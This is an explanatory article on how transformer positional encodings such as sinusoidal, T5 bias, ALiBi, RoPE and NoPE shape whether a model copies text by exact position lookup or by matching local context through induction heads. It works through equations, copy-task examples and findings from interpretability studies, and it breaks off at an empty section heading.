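# How positional encodings lead transformers to match local context instead of looking up exact positions

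## What is the difference between finding a token by position and by context?

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence by letting each element draw information from the others. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and nearly all large language models now use it. A language model works on tokens, which are short chunks of text such as a word, part of a word or a single digit. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every possible next token. To write a longer text, the software uses those probabilities to pick one token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, in a loop called autoregressive generation.

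Much of a language model's work consists of retrieving the right earlier token, as when it repeats a phone number, fills in a form or quotes a line of code. It can do this in two ways. Position lookup retrieves a token because of its index or its distance from a known point, regardless of the surrounding text. Context matching retrieves a token because the text just before it resembles the text just produced. On most text both methods retrieve the same token, but they can retrieve different tokens when the text repeats itself.

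The distinction predates the transformer. In *Neural Turing Machines*, Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014) gave a neural network an external memory with both "content-based" and "location-based" addressing. They illustrated the need for location with multiplication, since a procedure that computes *x* times *y* has to fetch both variables whatever values they hold. They noted that content-based addressing is strictly more general, because a memory cell's content can include its location. But some forms of generalization in their experiments depended on built-in location-based addressing. A transformer's attention is content-based addressing with position information added.

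### How attention retrieves a token

Inside the model each token is a vector, a list of numbers. At every layer an attention head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value. The query of the current token is compared with the keys of the tokens available to it, and the better a key fits, the more of that token's value flows into the result. Vaswani and colleagues wrote the whole operation as

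$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values, and $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores from growing with the size of the vectors. For a single token at position $i$, the weight on an earlier token at position $j$ is

$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m=1}^{i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})}$$

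and the head's output is the sum of the values $v_j$, each multiplied by its weight. The softmax is the step that turns scores into positive weights adding up to 1. It exaggerates differences: scores of 5, 1 and 1 become weights of about 96%, 2% and 2%. It cannot break a tie, however. Two tokens with the same score get the same weight, and the head returns an even blend of their values.

The sum in the denominator stops at $i$ because of the causal mask. During training the model predicts every token of a text at once, so it must not have access to the tokens it is supposed to predict. The mask sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity, which gives them zero weight.

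### Where order comes from

The formula doesn't use position. Each score depends only on two vectors, and a sum is the same in any order. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy, 2025) points out that if a transformer has neither position information nor a causal mask, shuffling the earlier tokens doesn't change its next prediction. For such a model, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would be the same input.

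The causal mask breaks this symmetry, though only from the second layer on. In the first layer, the last token of either sentence attends to the same unordered set of tokens. But "bites" attends only to itself and the token before it, which is "dog" in one sentence and "man" in the other. Its output vector therefore differs between the two sentences, and the second layer can use the difference.

This signal is surprisingly useful. In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained models whose only source of position information was the causal mask, a setup now known as NoPE. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. With 1.3 billion parameters, the NoPE model reached 13.10, compared with 13.05 for the same model with learned absolute encodings (a vector for each index)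 and 12.51 with ALiBi, which penalizes distant tokens. Masked language models, which fill in blanks and use no causal mask, did much worse without positional encodings, with a perplexity of 147 compared with about 4 for the versions that had them.

Haviv and colleagues conjectured that the model in effect counts the tokens before each token, so one with 40 tokens before it must be the forty-first. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, proved that a single layer can recover positions from the mask. For example, if a head gives every available token the same score, the softmax splits the weight equally. The first token in the text then gets a weight of $1/t$ at position $t$, and later layers can use that number. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization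 in Transformers*, consider this a weaker resource than an explicit vector for every index, and the arithmetic suggests why. The weight falls from 1 to 0.5 between positions 1 and 2, but by only about one millionth between positions 1,000 and 1,001.

Measurements on trained models are consistent with this. When Haviv and colleagues trained small classifiers to read a token's position from the model's internal vectors, the predictions became less precise further into the sequence. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) found in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* that the growing denominator of the softmax also leaks absolute position into models whose encoding is supposed to carry only distances. The leak was concentrated in roughly the first 25 tokens.

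To let a model locate tokens exactly, most designers therefore add a positional encoding, which gives attention information about where tokens are. Absolute encodings mark each token's index, relative encodings depend on the distance between two tokens, and the rotary encoding (RoPE), used by most large language models, rotates queries and keys by an angle proportional to position.

### The copy task

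Copying is a convenient test of retrieval because it needs no knowledge or reasoning and the answer is easy to check. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, use a template with four parts: a fixed prefix of *a* tokens, a string *s* of length *n*, a delimiter of *b* tokens, and then *s* again, which the model must produce. The prefix and delimiter tokens are all different and never occur in *s*, so they can serve as anchors, unique tokens from which other positions can be measured. In their synthetic experiments, *s* consists of 0s and 1s, with *a* = 2 and *b* = 3.

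The distance back to the wanted token follows from counting. The original of the *k*-th copied token stands at position *a* + *k*. The copy of it will stand at position *a* + *n* + *b* + *k*, but at the moment of prediction that place is still empty. The query comes from the last token already there, at position *a* + *n* + *b* + *k* − 1. Subtracting gives

$$(a+n+b+k-1)-(a+k)=n+b-1.$$

The distance does not depend on *k*, so it is the same for every copied token, but it does depend on *n*. With *b* = 3, the original is 6 places back for a string of 4 tokens and 102 places back for a string of 100. This is a length-dependent offset, unlike a fixed offset such as "the previous token", which is always one place back. A model that has learned to go back 6 places here copies only strings of length 4.

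Wen and colleagues describe two algorithms for the task. The position-based one derives some representation of the index *k* and uses it to fetch the *k*-th source token. It does not have to compute *n* explicitly. It can measure how far the last token stands past the end of the delimiter, and fetch the token one step further than that past the end of the prefix. This still takes careful arithmetic over positions. The context-based algorithm takes the last few copied tokens, finds the same few in the source and outputs whatever follows them there. It involves no counting, and a few attention layers suffice for it. (The attention heads that carry it out go by the name of induction heads.)

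### One string, copied both ways

Take the string 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 1, so that *n* = 8 and the offset is 10. The model starts from these thirteen tokens:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A₁ | A₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | B₁ | B₂ | B₃ |

The copy will fill positions 14 to 21. Position lookup goes back ten places at every step. In this example, context matching searches the source for the last three copied tokens, so it needs another way to copy the first three. From the fourth token on, the two algorithms run as follows.

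| Token to predict | Position lookup | Last three copied tokens | Where they occur in the source | What follows them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4th | 16 − 10 = 6, a 0 | 0 1 1 | 3–5 and 7–9 | 0 or 1 |
| 5th | 17 − 10 = 7, a 0 | 1 1 0 | 4–6 | 0 |
| 6th | 18 − 10 = 8, a 1 | 1 0 0 | 5–7 | 1 |
| 7th | 19 − 10 = 9, a 1 | 0 0 1 | 6–8 | 1 |
| 8th | 20 − 10 = 10, a 1 | 0 1 1 | 3–5 and 7–9 | 0 or 1 |

Position lookup is right every time. Context matching is right at the fifth, sixth and seventh tokens and ties at the fourth and eighth, because 0 1 1 occurs twice in the source and a different token follows each occurrence. A tie-breaking rule that uses only the three tokens and the source can't get both steps right, because its input is the same at both and the correct answers are 0 and 1. If the search also covers the copy made so far, the eighth step gets worse, because the copy has its own 0 1 1 at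 positions 14 to 16, followed by a 0. Two of the three matches are then followed by the wrong token.

A window of four tokens would be enough to determine the eighth step, since 0 0 1 1 occurs only once in the source. But a longer window can still match in more than one place if the source contains a longer repeat. There are only eight possible windows of three binary tokens, so any binary string of eleven or more tokens must repeat one of them. In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) constructed a small transformer that copies by matching runs of *m* tokens. Their guarantee that it copies correctly covers only strings in which no such run repeats. For random strings of length *L* over an alphabet of *D* tokens, they bound the chance of a repeat by $L^2D^{-m}$. With 100 random letters and a window of five, that is less than one in a thousand. With 100 random 0s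 and 1s, keeping the bound below one in a thousand requires a window of 24.

The extreme case is a string of one token repeated throughout. Every window then matches everywhere, which is harmless until the end of the string because the next token is always the same. But *Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) observes that local context doesn't show how much of the string the model has already copied, so the model can't use it to tell when to stop.

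Position lookup also has a weakness, because it must be exact. In the example, going back nine places instead of ten returns a 1 for the fifth token, which is a 0 in the string.

### Which algorithm a model ends up with

Suppose the training data consist of short random strings over a large alphabet. Both algorithms copy practically all of them without error, and so does a crude third one that stores a separate offset for every length in the training set. Because the data don't favor any of the three, which one a model learns depends on inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and its training to settle on one solution among those that fit the data. The idea goes back to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who in 1980 defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" other than consistency with the training examples. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) starts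 its discussion of inductive bias from this definition.

One way to find out which solution a model has learned is to test it on inputs longer than any in its training. Success on these longer inputs is called length generalization. Kazemnejad and colleagues tested it on ten tasks, including copying. They trained on instances up to length 20, tested up to length 40, and counted an answer as correct only if it matched exactly. For copying, the corresponding measure is exact-copy accuracy, the share of strings reproduced without error. Even a model that gets each token right 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, reproduces only about 37% of 1,000-token strings exactly.

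A model can score well on longer strings by matching context instead of looking up positions. Stored offsets would fail just past the training limit, but context matching works at any length as long as the strings do not repeat themselves. Jelassi and colleagues trained a transformer on random strings of up to 50 tokens, using an encoding they had designed for matching, and it copied random strings of up to 1,000 tokens almost perfectly. Strings with repeats are needed to tell the two algorithms apart.

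Training may find only some of the methods a transformer can represent. A proof can establish what the model can represent, but finding out what it learns takes experiments. As Graves and colleagues wrote in 2014, "what is possible in principle is not always what is simple in practice." Kazemnejad and colleagues proved that a transformer with no positional encoding (NoPE) can represent both absolute and relative position, and then found that the attention patterns of their trained NoPE models most resembled those of models with a particular relative encoding.

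Guo and colleagues found that leading commercial models copy random strings almost flawlessly but often make long runs of a repeated letter too long or too short, as one would expect from context matching. But this kind of test measures the combined effect of a model's encoding, training data and later fine-tuning, so it cannot show on its own that the encoding is responsible.

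## What does each positional encoding make easy for attention?

Whether a positional encoding leads a transformer to match local context instead of looking up exact positions depends first on what the encoding adds to the attention formula. Position information can enter through the token vectors before the head processes them, through the scores, or through the values. Where it enters affects which retrievals are easy, meaning that a single head can do them with its fixed, learned matrices and without an intermediate result from an earlier layer.

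### Absolute encodings

The original transformer puts position into the token vectors. Before the first layer, Vaswani and colleagues add to each token's vector a second vector of the same size, which depends only on the token's index:

$$PE_{(pos,\,2i)}=\sin\!\left(\frac{pos}{10000^{2i/d}}\right),\qquad PE_{(pos,\,2i+1)}=\cos\!\left(\frac{pos}{10000^{2i/d}}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the size of the vector (512 in their model) and $i$ numbers the pairs of entries. Each pair turns like a clock hand, at a constant speed as the token position increases. The fastest hand completes a turn about every 6 tokens and the slowest about every 60,000. Vaswani and colleagues also tried learned positional encodings and got nearly identical translation quality.

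The head multiplies the sum of the two vectors by its three matrices, so position ends up in the queries, the keys and the values alike. Write $x_i$ for the content of the token at position $i$, $e_i$ for its positional code, and $M$ for the combined effect of the query and key matrices. Before scaling, the score splits into four terms:

$$(x_i+e_i)^{\top}M(x_j+e_j)=x_i^{\top}Mx_j+x_i^{\top}Me_j+e_i^{\top}Mx_j+e_i^{\top}Me_j$$

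*Momentum Attention* (2026) gives the same expansion for codes added directly to queries and keys, and labels the terms content–content, content–position, position–content and position–position. The first term compares content, and the last allows lookup by position alone.

That last term makes fixed offsets cheap. For a clock hand with speed $\omega$, the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) derives

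$$\begin{bmatrix}\sin((i+\delta)\omega)\\ \cos((i+\delta)\omega)\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}\cos\delta\omega & \sin\delta\omega\\ -\sin\delta\omega & \cos\delta\omega\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}\sin i\omega\\ \cos i\omega\end{bmatrix}$$

The matrix depends on the shift $\delta$ but not on the index $i$, so one learned matrix shifts every position's code by $\delta$ places. If $M$ contains the shift by $-\delta$, the last term becomes $\sum_\omega\cos((i-\delta-j)\omega)$, which is largest at $j=i-\delta$, so the head favors the token $\delta$ places back. Vaswani and colleagues chose sines and cosines partly because they expected this property to help the model attend by relative position. *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026), a survey, cautions that the original transformer does not use the dot product of two codes as its score, so training still has to find a matrix that exploits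 the structure.

### Looking up a given index

Absolute codes also permit direct lookup. *Preisach Attention* (Frydrych, 2026) sets the query to the code of the wanted position $p$ and each key to the code of its own position. The score of token $j$ is then $\sum_\omega\cos((p-j)\omega)$. The cosines all equal 1 only when $j=p$, so a head that puts all its weight on the highest score returns the token at position $p$.

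A softmax head only approximates this. With 512 entries, the score is 256 at the right position and about 249 at its neighbors. Dividing by $\sqrt{512}$ shrinks the gap from 7 to 0.3, so the right token gets only 1.4 times as much attention as each neighbor. To put nearly all its attention on one token, the head needs larger query and key weights, or more weight on the high-frequency components.

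The construction also takes the wanted index as an input, but in copying the model has to compute that index itself. In the example from the previous section, the model predicts the fifth copied token from position 17, the last delimiter token is at 13 and the source string starts at 3, so the wanted index is 17 − 13 + 3 = 7.

An absolute encoding helps with part of this. Because the values carry position too, a head can attend to the delimiter and bring back the code of 13. The subtraction is harder. The model has to turn the codes of 17 and 13 into the code of their difference, and the rule for that is

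$$\sin((i-m)\omega)=\sin i\omega\cos m\omega-\cos i\omega\sin m\omega$$

for each hand, with a similar rule for the cosine. This requires multiplying entries of one code by entries of the other. An attention head returns a weighted sum, so the multiplication falls mostly to the feed-forward layers, the small networks that process each token's vector separately, and they can only approximate it. A fixed matrix $M$ cannot take over the job, because the matrix that shifts by 10 places is the wrong one for a string whose offset is 102.

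Learned encodings allow the same direct lookup but offer no formula for subtracting positions, so a model has to learn the results from examples. They also have no vector for any index beyond the longest training input. Sinusoidal codes exist for every index, and Vaswani and colleagues hoped this would let a model handle longer inputs than it had trained on. Press, Smith and Lewis (2021) tested this in *Train Short, Test Long* using language models for Wikipedia text. When the training inputs were 512 tokens long, perplexity improved for about 20 tokens past that length, stayed level until about 50 and then got worse.

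### A vector or a number for each distance

Relative encodings skip the subtraction by giving attention the distance directly. Shaw, Uszkoreit and Vaswani (2018), in *Self-Attention with Relative Position Representations*, learn one vector for each distance and add it to the key:

$$s_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot\left(k_j+a^{K}_{\mathrm{clip}(j-i)}\right)}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The clip function replaces any distance greater than a limit $K$ with $K$. A second set of vectors, added to the values in the same way, passes the distance of the retrieved token to later layers.

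The extra term $q_i\cdot a^K$ favors certain distances depending on the query, so different tokens can favor different distances. This makes any fixed offset below the limit $K$ easy to attend to. The encoding doesn't distinguish between distances past the limit. Shaw and colleagues used limits of 16 and 8. With a limit of 16 and the copy template above, the token to be copied falls into the shared last category once the string reaches 14 tokens.

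Their translation experiments showed little benefit from raising the limit. A model with no position information scored 12.5 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. Letting the model distinguish only whether another token came before, after or at the current position ($K=1$) raised the score to 25.5, and every larger limit up to 256 gave 25.8 or 25.9. As they point out, stacked layers can combine short-range information to cover longer distances, so translation may still depend on those distances. But the result does mean that precise lookup over a long distance could not raise the score on this benchmark. Removing the position vectors added to the values made no difference either.

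T5, a language model from Google, reduced the vector to a single number. In the notation of Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Addressing in Language Models via Contextualized Equivariant Positional Encoding*, the score is

$$s_{ij}=q_i\cdot k_j+b(i,j),\qquad b(i,j)=r_{\min(i-j,\,L_{\max})}$$

where the $r$ are learned numbers. The softmax exponentiates the scores, so adding a bias of $b$ multiplies a token's weight, before normalization, by $\exp(b)$. A bias of 10 at distance 6 is a factor of about 22,000, enough to make a head go back six tokens almost regardless of what is there. The bias does not depend on the query, so unlike in Shaw's version the preferred distance is the same for every token.

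Other encodings in this group replace the learned numbers with a formula. Zhu and colleagues list Kerple, whose penalty grows with the logarithm or a power of the distance, and FIRE, in which a small neural network computes the bias.

### ALiBi

ALiBi uses the simplest formula of all, a straight line:

$$s_{ij}=q_i\cdot k_j-m\,(i-j)$$

Each head has its own slope $m$, fixed before training. For eight heads, Press and colleagues use the slopes 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ..., 1/256. They tried trainable slopes, but these did not extrapolate well. They don't divide the penalty by $\sqrt{d_k}$, so it reaches the softmax at full size. The table compares two tokens with equal content scores, one at the stated distance and one at distance 0.

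| Slope | Penalty at distance 100 | Factor on the weight | Penalty at distance 1,000 | Factor on the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 50 | 2 × 10⁻²² | 500 | practically 0 |
| 1/16 | 6.25 | 0.002 | 62.5 | 7 × 10⁻²⁸ |
| 1/256 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 3.9 | 0.02 |

Suppose the model is copying a string of 100 tokens, and the token it should copy next is 102 places back. In the head with slope 1/2, that token's content score would have to be about 50 higher than those of nearby tokens to compete with them, so for practical purposes this head cannot reach it. In three of the eight heads, those with slopes 1/64, 1/128 and 1/256, the token keeps at least a fifth of its weight.

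ALiBi heads with shallow slopes can attend to distant tokens but cannot pick out an exact position among them. At slope 1/256, the penalties for two neighboring tokens differ by 0.004, which makes their weights differ by 0.4%, so the choice among distant tokens has to come from their content. A steeper slope separates neighbors better (by a factor of 1.65 at slope 1/2), but it always favors the nearer one. No slope favors the token 6 places back over the token 5 places back. ALiBi makes it easy to find the most recent token that fits the query.

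For copying, the most recent of several tied matches is often the wrong one. Take the 8-token string from the previous section and a head with slope 1/2 that matches the last three copied tokens. At the fourth token, the two matches in the source point to a 0 ten places back and a 1 six places back. The recency penalty gives the 1 about 88% of the weight, but the correct token is the 0. At the eighth token, the correct token is a 1 ten places back, but a match within the copy points to a 0 three places back, which gets about 97% of the weight.

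None of this shows up in ordinary language modeling, where recent text usually matters most. Press and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model with ALiBi on 1,024-token inputs. On 2,048-token inputs, it matched the perplexity of a sinusoidal model trained at that length. They also report strong performance on sequences of up to 10,000 tokens. Part of the reason may be that most heads give distant tokens very little weight, so a longer input barely changes what they compute. A model can have low perplexity on long inputs and still be unable to retrieve a particular distant token.

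### RoPE

The rotary encoding turns vectors instead of adding anything to them. It cuts each query and key into pairs of entries, treats every pair as an arrow in a plane, and turns each pair at its own speed. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?*, write the rotation speeds as

$$g_m=\theta^{-2(m-1)/d},\qquad m=1,\dots,d/2$$

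in radians per token. The first pair turns by 1 radian per token. With the usual base $\theta=10{,}000$, the last turns by roughly 1/10,000.

Let $R^{\,i}$ be the matrix that rotates every pair by the angle for position $i$. The score between a query at position $i$ and a key at position $j$ is the dot product of the two rotated vectors:

$$(R^{\,i}q)^{\top}(R^{\,j}k)=q^{\top}(R^{\,i})^{\top}R^{\,j}k=q^{\top}R^{-i}R^{\,j}k=q^{\top}R^{\,j-i}k$$

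The first step applies the rule for the transpose of a product. The second uses the fact that the transpose of a rotation is the same rotation backwards. The third adds the angles of two rotations in the same plane. The result depends on the positions $i$ and $j$ only through their difference, so the score is determined by the two content vectors and the offset between the tokens. A query at position 17 and a key at position 7 get the same score as the same two vectors at positions 1,017 and 1,007.

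Written out pair by pair, the score is

$$s_{ij}=\sum_{m}|q^{(m)}|\,|k^{(m)}|\cos\big(\varphi_m-(i-j)\,g_m\big)$$

where $\varphi_m$ is the angle from the query arrow to the key arrow before any rotation. Content sets the lengths and the starting angles, and distance turns the angles. (How trained models divide the fast and slow pairs between position and content is a separate question.)

This form makes it easy to attend to the token at any fixed offset. To attend $r$ tokens back, Barbero and colleagues give every token the same query $q$ and the key $R^{\,r}q$, which is the query turned forward by $r$ steps. The angle $\varphi_m$ is then $r g_m$, so every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $i-j=r$. Lengthening the vectors sharpens this peak as much as desired. In the first layer of Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, they found a head that attends to the previous token whatever it is,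 using a mechanism that closely resembles their construction.

RoPE has no built-in preference for recent tokens, although its inventors argued that it makes attention fade with distance. Barbero and colleagues showed that this argument assumes queries and keys point the same way before rotation. If they start out misaligned, rotation can bring them closer together as distance grows, which raises the score. For random queries and keys, the expected score is zero at every distance. Zhu and colleagues group RoPE with ALiBi among encodings that weaken position lookup by imposing a fixed pattern, typically one that decays, but this criticism fits ALiBi much better.

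Like ALiBi and the T5 bias, RoPE acts in every layer and leaves the values alone. Press and colleagues suspected that keeping position out of the values helps with longer inputs. For copying it has a cost. A RoPE head that attends to the delimiter brings back the information that the token is a delimiter, but not its index, as an absolute encoding would allow. The model has to recover the distance indirectly, from how strongly the head attends. (Some newer designs rotate the values too.)

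### NoPE

With no positional encoding (NoPE), the score is the plain dot product $q_i\cdot k_j$. A head can easily compare content at any distance, and the score of a match does not fall as the text grows. Looking up a position is hard, even one token back. Barbero and colleagues proved that a NoPE head cannot learn to attend to the previous token, using a sequence with repeated tokens as the counterexample. In a run such as 1 1 1, the keys are identical, so a first-layer head cannot favor the middle 1 over the first.

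Later layers can draw on the causal mask, but Barbero and colleagues doubt that the proofs of what a model can recover from it hold in practice, because the proofs rely on feed-forward networks that can approximate any function. When they trained 2-billion-parameter versions of Gemma from scratch on Wikipedia text, NoPE did worse than RoPE, with a perplexity of 4.86 compared with 4.46.

### Shift invariance and the copy task

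RoPE, ALiBi, the T5 bias and NoPE share a property that Wen and colleagues call shift invariance. The score has the form

$$s_{ij}=f(i-j,\;q_i,\;k_j)$$

for some function $f$. Insert a thousand tokens in front of a passage, and no score between two tokens inside the passage changes, provided that their queries and keys stay the same. (The weights can still change through the denominator of the softmax.)

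| Encoding | Where position enters | Position in the values? | Shift-invariant scores? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinusoidal or learned absolute | Token vectors, before the first layer | Yes | No, though a head can learn to approximate them |
| Shaw's relative vectors | Keys and values | Yes, as a distance | Yes |
| T5 bias | Scores | No | Yes |
| ALiBi | Scores | No | Yes |
| RoPE | Queries and keys | No | Yes |
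| NoPE | Nowhere explicitly | No | Yes |

Shift invariance suits most of what language models do because the relations between tokens are usually the same anywhere in a document. The survey's examples are the nearest definition to the left of a word and the parameter two tokens to the right. A shift-invariant head that learns such a relation at position 50 can apply it at position 5,000.

The same property makes copying by position harder. In the earlier example, the strings of 4 and 100 tokens have offsets of 6 and 102. If the last copied token is a 1 in both cases, the first-layer query is also the same, because it depends only on that token. The function $f$ is the same too, because training has fixed it. To copy by position, the head would have to favor a different distance in each case, which it can't do with identical queries and identical candidate keys (0s and 1s). A deeper layer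 can avoid this problem only if earlier layers have written something about the length, or about each token's place in its string, into the vectors from which it forms its queries and keys.

The difficulty would disappear if all strings had the same length. For example, Barbero and colleagues' construction with $r=10$ copies every 8-token string with one head. The obstacle for RoPE is therefore the variable length rather than the distance. Under ALiBi, distance is also an obstacle.

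Context matching, by contrast, needs only two operations that these encodings make easy. It uses short fixed offsets to find out which tokens came just before, and it compares content. Wen and colleagues argue that this is why models fall back on context matching, and they describe retrieval at a length-dependent offset as unnatural for relative encodings such as RoPE. Their argument is sound about which method needs fewer steps, but it does not settle which one training prefers.

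A relative encoding need not be shift-invariant. FIRE divides the logarithm of the distance by the logarithm of a quantity that grows with the query's index, so its bias depends on roughly how far back a token lies relative to the length of the text before the query. In the copy task, this relative distance changes as copying proceeds. For a long string, the wanted token is almost at the start of the text when copying begins and about halfway back when it ends.

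### Which encodings current models use

OpenAI's GPT-3 and AI21 Labs' Jurassic-1 used learned absolute position vectors. GPT-J adopted RoPE in 2021, and by 2024 Llama 3 and Gemma used it too.

RoPE remains the standard choice. Wen and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that most state-of-the-art language models use it. In *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*, Wu, Du and Peng (2026) describe RoPE and its variants as widely used in models for long inputs, and their experiments cover Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Developers of the leading closed models seldom say which positional encoding they use, so the evidence comes mostly from open-weight models.

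Most variants keep the rotation but change its speeds. Llama 3 raised the base $\theta$ from 10,000 to 500,000, which slows the rotation of every pair except the first. The derivation above still holds, because the score depends only on content and distance for any choice of speeds.

Hybrids go further and leave RoPE out of some layers. Meta's Llama 4 (2025) interleaves layers that use RoPE with layers that have no positional encoding, and Wen and colleagues included a similar hybrid, RNoPE, in their copying experiments. On the analysis above, the RoPE layers make it easy to attend at fixed offsets, while the other layers can match content without the match weakening with distance. Both kinds of layer are shift-invariant, so neither makes it easy to attend at a length-dependent offset.

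## How do transformers copy by matching local context?

Trained transformers typically match context using two attention heads in different layers, the later of which is called the induction head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines this head by its behavior on a random sequence of tokens that occurs twice. During the second occurrence, the head attends to the token that followed the current token the first time (prefix matching) and makes the model more likely to predict that token (copying).

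### The two-layer circuit

*What Survives the Reset* (Fittschen, Messner and colleagues, 2026) traces the circuit on the sequence a b c a b, where the expected next token is c.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | a | b | c | a | b |
| Added by the previous-token head | – | "preceded by a" | "preceded by b" | "preceded by c" | "preceded by a" |

In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and adds that token's identity to the current position's vector. The vector at position 3 then encodes its own token, c, and the b before it. In a later layer, the induction head forms its query from the current token, the b at position 5, and its keys from what the earlier head added. The query matches the key at position 3, where the head's value is the token itself, so the output is c. Once the model has appended the c, the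 same procedure matches position 4 and outputs an a. This circuit only works forward, so finding what came before a token requires a different circuit.

One ordinary layer is not enough to copy by matching local context. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that the current token and the token to retrieve share no information at the start. The vector at position 3 doesn't indicate that a b came before it until some head adds that information.

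The only position information the circuit needs is an offset of one. With RoPE, a single head can supply it, using the construction from the previous section with $r=1$. Fittschen and colleagues analyzed a trained RoPE model with 127 million parameters. In its previous-token heads, the queries and keys are almost the same for every token, so attention depends on distance alone. The fast-rotating pairs produce the attention peak one token back. Without those pairs, one head's average attention to the preceding token fell from 0.99 to 0.08. The induction heads put 84–88% of their queries and keys in the slow pairs. These pairs barely rotate over short distances, so the heads can use them to compare content. Removing both previous-token heads cut one induction head's attention to the right token from 0.70 to 0.01.

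Without a positional encoding (NoPE), a single attention head provably cannot attend to the previous token. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) gives a three-layer NoPE construction whose first layer recovers each token's index.

### Do trained models rely on it?

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly within the first few billion tokens. At the same time, the models became much better at using earlier text. Models predict the 500th token of a text better than the 50th, and this advantage grew from less than 0.15 nats (a unit of prediction error) to about 0.4. One-layer models showed neither change.

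The same transition made some predictions worse. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models got better at completing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times, but worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" followed both earlier occurrences of "Mrs". This is the basic error of context matching, here with a window of one token.

Olsson and colleagues also intervened on the models, because timing alone cannot show that induction heads caused the improvement. They changed the architecture so that each key became a learned blend of the token's own key and the preceding token's key. This builds the one-token offset into a single layer, and one-layer models with the change then improved too. When they removed heads from trained models, they found that induction heads provided almost all of the advantage on later tokens in small attention-only models. They had no such test for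 their largest models, which went up to 13 billion parameters, and described the evidence there as correlational.

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, tested the effect of removing attention heads from two larger models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They scored every head by its prefix matching on repeated random tokens, then replaced the outputs of the top 1% or 3% with their averages. In one task, the model saw ten labeled examples and then judged whether four letters followed a pattern such as X H X H, where guessing gives 50% accuracy.

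| Llama-3-8B, letter-repetition task | Top 1% of heads | Top 3% of heads |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Induction heads removed | 59.7% | 51.5% |
| Only their matching attention blocked | 65.3% | 58.7% |
| Random heads from the same layers removed | 85.9% | 79.7% |

In the third row, Crosbie and Shutova kept the heads but blocked them from attending to tokens that had followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. This removed most of the accuracy, so the heads contributed mainly through matching. However, the task involves pattern recognition rather than copying, so these results do not measure how much the models depend on induction heads when they copy.

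Fittschen and colleagues tested their account of the circuit by writing its weights by hand into an otherwise random model. Before any training, the model's induction heads put 0.74 to 0.81 of their attention on the right token. After 30 million words of English, it had a perplexity of 70.5, compared with 88.4 for a model that started from entirely random weights. The random model formed its own induction heads between about 15 and 30 million words, and by 300 million words the advantage of starting with the circuit was almost gone. The circuit evidently helps predict ordinary text enough for training to find it quickly.

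### Pointer arithmetic in GPT-2

Olsson and colleagues also report evidence of a second mechanism in GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, which they call "pointer-arithmetic". Ji-An, Benna and colleagues (2024), in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, spell out its steps. On a b c a b, it works as follows:

1. At position 5, an early head compares the current token with earlier ones and finds the other b, at position 2.
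2. That head copies the positional code of position 2, rather than the token, into the vector at position 5.
3. The induction head turns this code into the code for position 3 and uses it as its query.
4. The query matches the positional code at position 3, and the head outputs the c.

This circuit shifts the query, whereas the standard circuit shifts the keys by one place. It needs values that contain absolute positions, which GPT-2 has because of its learned positional encoding. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) contrasts GPT-2 with Gemma-2, whose values lack absolute positions because it uses RoPE. The values in the models that Olsson and colleagues trained also lack them, so those models could not use this circuit.

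Despite the name, this is still context matching, because the pointer comes from a content match and position is used only in the last step. If b occurs twice earlier in the text, the early head returns a blend of two positional codes, which gives the induction head no basis for choosing between the two candidates.

How much GPT-2 uses the pointer mechanism is unclear. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of how GPT-2 small completes sentences with two names, found heads that attend to an earlier copy of the current token and hypothesized that they pass on that copy's position. That would be the first half of the mechanism. But the study described the induction heads in the same circuit as working with previous-token heads, as in the standard account.

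### Matching longer runs

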